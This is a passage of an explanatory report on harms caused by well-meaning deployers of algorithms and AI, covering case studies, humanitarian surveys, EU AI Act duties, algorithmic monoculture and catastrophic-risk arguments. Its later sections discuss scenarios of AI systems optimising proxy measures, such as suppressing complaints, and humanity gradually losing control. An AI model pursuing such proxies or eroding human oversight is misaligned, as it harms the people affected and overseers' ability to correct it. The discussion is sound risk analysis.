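The 4 percent is a share of all generative AI papers, including those on making models faster or cheaper, not just of safety papers. A fairer comparison is each count multiplied by the last column and divided by the number of safety papers, which was 255 for the companies and 438 for the universities on the same weighting. If the last column applies equally to both groups, these areas made up about 12 percent of the companies' safety papers and 19 percent of the universities'. About two-fifths of the companies' share was work on accuracy problems such as fabricated answers.

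The search also had no terms for welfare, schools or humanitarian aid. A medical paper counted only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The study counted all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own research, but other papers had to mention language models or related technology. Research on the American hospital's score or Wisconsin's dropout warnings would therefore normally fall outside the sample. The study is good evidence that leading AI companies publish little about how their models behave in use, but it cannot show that nobody studies deployers.

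### What aid workers report

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit, ran two surveys of humanitarian staff about their use of AI. The first, in May and June 2025, reached more than 2,500 people in 144 countries (Parkinson, 2026, *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*). The second, in January 2026, drew 1,729 responses (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 2026, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?*).

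In January 2026, 95 percent of respondents had used AI tools for work, and 75 percent used them daily or weekly. Only 23 percent said their organisation had a formal AI policy, while 16 percent said one was being written and 45 percent said there was none. Just 9 percent described AI as widely integrated in their organisation, so staff mostly use it on their own initiative. About two-thirds used commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, mainly for writing, research and translation.

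In UN agencies, 39 percent of respondents reported a policy, compared with 31 percent in international charities and 13 percent in local organisations. Staff in local organisations were the heaviest daily users.

People chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to, so the true rate of use may be lower. Some respondents may also not have known about a policy their employer had. The share reporting a policy rose by 1.5 percentage points between the surveys, which is too small a change to show a real increase. Even if both samples had been random, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 points at this sample size.

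It is less clear which harms a policy would prevent. A rule against pasting refugees' details into a commercial chatbot would protect people from a real danger, but it would not have affected the formula that WFP used in Lebanon, which specialists built. Fewer than one survey respondent in ten used AI for forecasting or machine learning. The surveys therefore describe a different problem from most of the cases, in which staff adopt a tool before their employer has made any decision about it.

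Money is part of the reason. Parkinson cites an analysis by Candid, an American organisation that collects data on charities, which found that 84 percent of non-profits needed funding to develop AI tools and 17 percent said their funders had talked to them about AI. But a tenth of respondents said their employer had no intention of adopting AI. Parkinson thinks this can be a sound decision, although staff will use AI anyway and still need rules.

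### Neglect by whom

Several other fields have studied harm of this kind for years, some of them since before AI safety existed as a field.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that accidents in complex systems often happen because nobody was controlling the danger, even when every part worked. Her method begins with a diagram of who controls what, showing the instructions they give and the information they get back. An analyst then asks what would happen at each link if the instruction or the information were wrong, late or missing. In Tessa's case, the supplier could change the replies and the charity could withdraw the chatbot, but the charity did not reliably hear about changes. A diagram would have exposed that gap before anyone received diet advice. Roel Dobbe has applied this approach to AI, and in 2020 he and Inioluwa Deborah Raji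 argued that AI safety work needed to cover the organisations around a system as well as the system itself.

Scholars of public administration noticed early on that software moves decisions away from caseworkers. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described Dutch agencies in which system designers had taken over much of the discretion that officials once had. Their description closely fits Robodebt, which began 13 years later. Human rights lawyers have also worked on these harms. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, reported on automated welfare systems in 2019, and a Dutch court halted a fraud-detection system called SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to private life.

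Humanitarian researchers have also proposed specific safeguards. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, Vinck and Pham (2026) argue that human review is a safeguard only if reviewers have the authority to intervene, understand the system's limits, and have access to its inputs and outputs, and if affected people can appeal. They argue that an agency should not use AI to decide who gets help unless people have a meaningful way to appeal.

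WFP's 2026 selection of Syrian refugees, which had no appeals process, would fail this test. But without the software, the agency would still have had to choose among families, and a checklist or lottery without appeals would have been no easier to contest. The rule is more convincing where the alternative to the software is a caseworker who has time to listen.

As far as the published accounts show, people known for work on AI safety produced almost none of the evidence in the nine cases, apart from OpenAI's part in one of the Penda studies. Health researchers found the fault in the American hospital's score, development economists ran the trial in Lebanon, journalists audited Kenya's formula, and a public inquiry documented Robodebt.

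In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much AI safety research differs from research in AI ethics, the field closest to it. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, some from peer-reviewed venues and the rest from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. Methods that involve affected people in design, and concern about people having no recourse against automated decisions, appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Unsafe exploration by learning agents, AI systems that improve themselves, and tampering with reward signals appeared almost only in the safety papers.

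A language model then scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. It rated 95.4 percent of the papers as doing little of either, and only 59 papers as doing both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned ethics research.

The separation is real but a little exaggerated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew the two sets from different sources, and a narrow technical paper would not necessarily discuss another field. The scoring also involved judgement. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement was closer after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

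One exception to the pattern is *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a safety framework for Indian public services, starting with education and lending. Unlike most other frameworks, it treats failing to reach the people a programme is for as a risk in itself. But it counts a harm as a safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably remove it. That would include the harm from the hospital score but exclude the harm to most of the families dropped in Lebanon.

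So safety researchers have mostly neglected these harms, though scholarship as a whole has not. Whether anyone is preventing them is a separate question. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, which includes Tessa. The database's founders hoped to copy aviation, where investigators publish the causes of each crash and the whole industry learns from them. Only 48 entries had any response recorded, such as an acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. Even among incidents added since 2023, when the editors began recording responses, the share is only 5.8 percent. A charity choosing a chatbot today can read that Tessa went wrong, but it will find little from the organisations involved about how to avoid the same failure.

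### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to put duties on deployers. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for deciding eligibility for public benefits, grading students and pricing health insurance.

Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must check that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it appears dangerous. It must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

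Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then send the results to a regulator.

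None of this applies yet. The rules for this list were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they now take effect on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management for providers.

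The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, also made two direct changes for deployers. They no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support staff learning. They may also now process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The new permission could matter a great deal, because the fault in the American hospital's score was visible only to someone who could compare patients by race, and many European hospitals would have hesitated to make that comparison.

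Critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Terren considers the duties too procedural, because they require records and oversight but no check that the institution is fit to run the system. A multinational with its own lawyers and a small firm with an off-the-shelf tool fall into the same risk class. Raposo (2026) thinks, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly provided more time. Both could be right about an organisation with little money, which may complete every form and have nobody left to test the software.

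The oversight duty has a similar weakness. It requires a competent reviewer but sets no minimum time per case, so an official who approves hundreds of decisions a day might formally comply.

The Act would also have applied to very few of the nine cases. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers deployers in the EU and those elsewhere whose system's output is used there. Only Amsterdam's welfare model meets that condition. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act even in Europe, because a fixed rule for averaging income does not "infer" anything in the Act's sense.

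### Registers and sector guidance

Public registers of algorithms instead let outsiders look at what governments are using. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022. British government departments publish records under a common standard. An entry typically describes what a system is for and what data it uses.

How much this helps depends on how much detail is published. An entry saying that the hospital's algorithm "identifies patients with complex needs" would have hidden the problem, but any health economist who read "predicts next year's cost of care" would have seen it. If Kenya's authority had published its weights, reporters would have saved months and families could have checked their own premiums, though applicants would also have found it easier to game the form.

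The CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises, offers the most specific guidance in the humanitarian sector. The British government funds the network's SAFE AI project. The network's *Risks in humanitarian AI* starts from people's right to know when automation is used, to understand how it affects a decision, and to contest the result. It also covers how risks change after deployment, the imbalance between deployers and developers, and when to refuse to use AI. Agencies can ignore the guidance without penalty because it is voluntary.

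In the next table, we assume that each measure had applied everywhere, to simple formulas as well as AI. We leave out Penda because its own monitoring had already caught the main problem.

| Case | Impact assessment before use | Detailed public register | Right to know and contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | Only if someone compared patients' health by race | Probably, since the target was cost | Unlikely, because patients could not compare their scores |
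| WFP in Lebanon | Not for most families | For a few, with more risk of false answers | For a few wrongly dropped families |
| Kenya's premiums | No, a written warning had already failed | Yes, months sooner | Yes, if appeals were quick and fair |
| England's grades | Possibly, for exceptional pupils in large classes | Possibly, if published before results day | Yes, but perhaps too late for university places |
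| Wisconsin's warnings | Only if it tested for false alarms by race | Yes, if it included test results | Unlikely, since most students did not know they had a score |
| Tessa | No, the software changed later | Only if the supplier recorded the change | No, users had no decision to contest |
| Robodebt | No, legal advice had already failed | Yes, the averaging was plainly wrong | Yes, if the department had to prove the debt |
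| Amsterdam | No, earlier checks missed the fault | Unlikely before the pilot | Only after someone was investigated |

These are judgements, and some could easily go the other way. But where a deployer already knows about the problem, openness and appeals work better than an assessment because they give other people something to act on. In Lebanon, none of the three would have changed much, though CDAC's right to know would at least have required a more honest text message than one telling families they did not qualify.

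### Would safety researchers add anything?

Even if safety researchers have neglected these harms, they may have been right to. There are few of them, and no other field studies some of their subjects, such as detecting deception by a model. Econometricians already understand why Kenya's formula overcharges the poor. A reinforcement learning specialist who took up the question would probably spend a year catching up with them.

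Suppose the benefit from n people working on a problem grows with the logarithm of n, so that early workers achieve more than later ones. One more person then adds about k/n, where k depends on how important the problem is. If 20 safety researchers and 980 people from other fields work on harm by deployers, a newcomer adds k/1,000, and the small number of safety researchers is irrelevant. But if only safety researchers can do some part of the work, n for that part is 20, and a newcomer to it adds 50 times as much for the same k. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument depends on whether such a part exists.

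The first of two good candidates is testing language models, which are replacing some of the older formulas. Fairness researchers know how to compare error rates between groups when every case has a score and an outcome. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice only in long conversations, or only when a user describes dieting as discipline, needs the adversarial testing that safety researchers have developed. Researchers in the two fields also need each other's help to interpret the results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that both fields question what current tests can establish, consider a joint account of this the largest opportunity for collaboration.

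Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. A charity that serves such a group needs to know about this, but none of the 59 papers that seriously combined the two fields dealt with technical robustness.

The second candidate is access to usage data. A company that hosts a model can see how thousands of deployers use it, including small ones that academics are unlikely to study. Outside researchers mostly have press reports and a few collections of old chat logs. Strauss and colleagues point out that in spring 2025 even Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered users of the company's own app but not businesses building on its models. A clinic chain or a charity's supplier would be one of those businesses.

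They propose giving access to this information in tiers. Companies would release privacy-protected logs and a record of each model's version, academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection in return, since their logs may reveal harms people could sue over. A public record of versions would also help deployers that don't know their supplier has changed the model.

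Such monitoring risks the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. Requests from a welfare office or an aid agency contain details about poor families and refugees, who seldom had a real choice about providing them. Vinck and Pham argue that commercial systems should not process sensitive humanitarian data unless their security, auditing and remedies meet humanitarian standards, and warn that anonymised data can often still identify people. A developer could learn a good deal from less data, such as how many customers use a model to decide who gets benefits and whether they have tested it for that purpose.

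## Whether such harms could become catastrophic

A sceptic can accept everything in the nine cases and still think AI safety researchers should work on something else. Some of the harm was grave, and the inquiry into Robodebt linked the scheme to suicides. But in eight of the nine cases something eventually ended or limited the harm, while human extinction would leave nobody to make corrections. Few people work on AI safety, so the sceptic wants them to concentrate on dangers that nobody could undo. The Google DeepMind paper similarly confines itself to harm on the scale of humanity. Kasirzadeh explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that researchers usually distinguish existential risks, which threaten extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover, from social risks such as discrimination, which are more local and leave room for recovery.

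Simple arithmetic supports the sceptic. With about 8 billion people in the world, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. But this favours work on preventing extinction only if the work lowers the chance by that much, which nobody can measure. A better appeals process for Kenya's premiums would save far fewer lives, but someone could check whether it worked.

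The record of corrections is also less reassuring than it looks, because it includes only faults that someone noticed. The sceptic considers the harm from one system at a time, but several writers argue that many systems together could do far more damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* adds that reckless deployment could end in catastrophe even if researchers solve alignment.

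### When every office uses the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) discusses *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Shared software can cause *correlated failure*, in which every decision-maker makes the same error about the same person.

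Suppose a poor family qualifies for food aid, health cover and a school grant, and each programme wrongly refuses 20 percent of eligible families. If the programmes err independently, the chance that the family is refused all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If they all use one model with the same data and cut-off, the chance is 20 percent.

| Programmes that wrongly refuse a family | Independent errors | One shared model |
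|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 80% |
| One | 38.4% | 0% |
| Two | 9.6% | 0% |
| All three | 0.8% | 20% |

Both columns contain the same number of wrong refusals, an average of 0.6 per family. More families get everything under the shared model, but among a million eligible families, 200,000 get nothing instead of 8,000. An audit of any single programme would not detect the difference, because each programme's error rate is 20 percent in both cases.

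*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. In the example, the ratio is 20 ÷ 0.8, or 25. In the paper's experiments with credit and census data, models that shared training data tended to fail the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. Results were mixed for shared *foundation models*, which developers adapt to many tasks. In one test with photographs, models built on the same foundation model overlapped less in their failures than models trained from scratch.

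Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. Toups and Bommasani's *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that in 11 datasets, every available model misclassified some of the same users.

The best evidence from real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened candidates with models from one supplier, pymetrics. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent failed all four screenings. If each model had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, about 3 percent would have failed all four. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent failed all ten screenings.

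The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which experimenters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies that probably had few suppliers in common. Rejections in that experiment were spread across applicants as they would be if each company had decided independently. This comparison may overstate the effect of shared software, because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so weaker ones would get more rejections even if no two employers used the same software.

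Job-seekers could also avoid being rejected everywhere by applying widely. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the supplier's models, every applicant passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, 25 applications brought the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models had been independent. A poor family cannot apply to 25 welfare offices, and countries with social registries may use a single assessment of a household for several programmes, which is close to the shared model in the example.

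Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when decision-makers share an algorithm, the average quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each one's own judgement. In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same pool. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second company has to take the next person on the list, when its own assessment might have found someone better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare here means the total value of the matches, which could be high even if some people are left with nothing.

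Monoculture is hard to measure. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 exam questions. The models agreed more often than their accuracy would predict, but much of the excess disappeared once the researchers allowed for some questions being harder than others. There may have been little monoculture, or the models may have been so alike that their shared mistakes made questions look hard. Welfare offices could face the same problem if every programme used one model, because a family that they all wrongly refused would look like one that did not qualify.

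One advantage of a shared system is that somebody can correct it everywhere at once. England's government reversed exam grades nationwide in four days. But a family refused by such a system is less likely than those pupils to see that something is wrong.

### Better and better at the wrong target

Proxies caused much of the harm in the nine cases, and people eventually noticed. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how people might become unable to notice. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score best, so it is most useful for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. For example, it is better suited to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this habit.

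At first, people notice when a measure differs from what they actually want, and they choose a better measure or add a rule. As the systems become more complicated, these corrections become too difficult for people, who delegate them to machines that also pursue something measurable. A police force might then reduce complaints by suppressing them. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they may be getting richer in the meantime.

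Robodebt resembles the early part of this story. The department defended the scheme by citing the share of letters that led to a debt, which rose whenever someone failed to reply. But tribunal members could identify the fault using only the law and some arithmetic. The case shows that an institution can pursue a bad measure for years, but it doesn't show that people become unable to recognise one.

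In the comments, Christiano added that this halfway period might be brief, perhaps about a year, and that people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, answered that it would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they would use it to build better AI and to reverse problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the ability to reverse such problems, they would go on to lose almost all control.

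Shulman's objection is strong wherever the people in charge want the problem fixed. But Kenya's insurance authority has had a detailed account of its formula's errors since May 2026 and still bases premiums on predicted incomes. Better tools for finding faults would not have been enough there.

### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh proposes an *accumulative hypothesis*, in which small disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individual emissions seem minor but add up. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have damaged economies and public trust. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into war.

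Well-intentioned deployers could cause only part of this, because the cyberattack requires someone who intends harm. They could contribute to the loss of trust, as the World Food Programme did when it cut food parcels in Lebanon. About half of the lost trust had returned after a year, so trust can recover, although the emergency cash that most of the affected families received may have helped.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the pandemic also shows that a connected world can absorb a severe shock.

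Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, identifies a more serious gap in Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which feedback only makes things worse and nobody mounts an effective opposition. In practice, people argue about new technologies, organise against them and change how institutions use them. This is a good reason to doubt a steady slide towards collapse, but Jedlička also thinks that conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be very disruptive.

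### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence without an attack or sudden takeover by machines. People steer governments and economies deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. States depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given governments a reason to educate people and grant them rights.

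If AI does most of this work, that reason weakens. Each step in handing over the work could look sensible to a well-meaning administrator, since software works day and night and may cost less than staff. Problems in one institution would also make problems in other institutions harder to correct. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers could use the profits to influence the laws meant to protect those workers.

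Kulveit and colleagues cite *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens because they need less tax from them. The World Food Programme also depends little on the people it serves, since donors fund it and refugees don't elect its managers. It told families that they "did not qualify" when money had run short, and it later selected recipients without allowing appeals. But it also ran a randomised trial of its own methods and published the harm it found. Evidently, staff who want to help can partly protect people whom their institution doesn't depend on, but AI may replace many of those staff.

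Jedlička's objection applies here too, since people losing their jobs and influence would probably resist while they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on different institutions reinforce one another, which makes resistance harder. They also assume that AI will outcompete people in almost every role. The nine cases can't show whether it will, because most of the systems were formulas that replaced one step of somebody's work.

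If the argument is right, aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to stop the process, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a plausible concrete plan for doing so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) assigns much of the responsibility to those downstream of developers who manage how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

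### From scores to whole tasks

A score replaces one judgement, whereas an *AI agent*, which carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, could collect a family's documents, decide its claim, write the letter and answer the appeal. There is still little evidence about agents in government or aid work. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes pressure on public bodies to use AI for inspections, fraud detection and help with rulings, but gives no results from agents in use. Humanitarian staff surveyed in January 2026 mainly used AI for writing, research and translation. The closest case is the software that takes some American survivors' claims from application to payment, although it cannot reject them.

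Errors are more likely in longer tasks. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task correctly about 90 percent of the time. Delegating the task to an agent also removes people who might object. The compliance officer and tribunal members who questioned Robodebt did not stop it, but they left evidence for the inquiry.

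A deployer might use more agents to check the first one, but copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested groups of ten agents that used the same model to answer forecasting questions. The number of independent forecasters to which such a group is equivalent is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ten agents and the measured correlation of about 0.68, the result is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4. The group was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent working alone. Correlations may be lower in casework, where a second agent can look for new documents. But if a model refuses a claim, an appeal to another copy of it would probably offer much less protection than it seems to.

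Agents could also make it far cheaper to correct mistakes. They could phone every family that was refused, ask about facts missing from the record and pass doubtful cases to an official. South Africa's government argued that handling its relief grant by hand would take too many staff, but agents would make that argument much weaker. Auditors could also use agents to test a system on thousands of invented applicants before launch.

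Xavier recommends sorting uses of AI partly by how easily someone can reverse an error, and deciding in advance which warning signs will trigger a system's suspension. An agency could let an AI agent approve and pay claims but leave refusals and debts to officials. A binding rule to halt once 40 percent of people failed to reply would have stopped Robodebt at its 2015 pilot.

### Does correction keep pace with deployment?

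The sceptic and the more worried writers disagree mainly about whether people will keep correcting harmful systems as fast as deployers launch them. If deployers launch n harmful systems a year, and auditors, courts and reporters correct a share c of those still running each year, the number running levels off at n ÷ c.

If 100 flawed systems are launched each year and a quarter of those running are corrected annually, the number running settles at 400. If launches double and the share corrected stays the same, it settles at 800. But if a fixed staff can correct only 50 systems a year, 100 launches a year increase the number running by 50 annually, without limit. Kulveit and colleagues fear a worse case, in which the spread of AI weakens the institutions that make corrections.

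A growing total of harm would be an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lost the ability to reduce it, so harm by well-intentioned deployers is unlikely to be existential on its own. For people who worry that such harms could become catastrophic, it matters more as one way institutions might lose the staff, independent evidence and public trust they need to correct their mistakes.

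The nine cases cannot show which pattern holds, because correction took anywhere from a day to 11 years and nobody has counted the harmful systems still running. The following observations would help:

| What to observe | Would support the sceptic | Would support the worried view |
|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to correction | It falls as deployers use more AI | It rises, or systems continue despite court orders |
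| Families whom several programmes wrongly refuse | About as many as independent errors would produce | Many times more, especially where programmes share a supplier |
| Checks on decisions | People outside the system can find its errors | One model decides claims, hears appeals and compiles the statistics |
| Switching a system off | Staff take over and the service continues | Nobody left can do the work |
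| Trust after a correction | It recovers | It keeps falling with each new failure |

An agency could start collecting some of this evidence now by having officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's answer. An office with 100,000 claims a year would get a sample of 500 by choosing one claim in 200. If the agent got 10 percent of those wrong, the margin of error on its error rate would be about 2.6 percentage points, assuming the officials were right. The exercise would also keep some staff in practice in case the agency had to switch the agent off.
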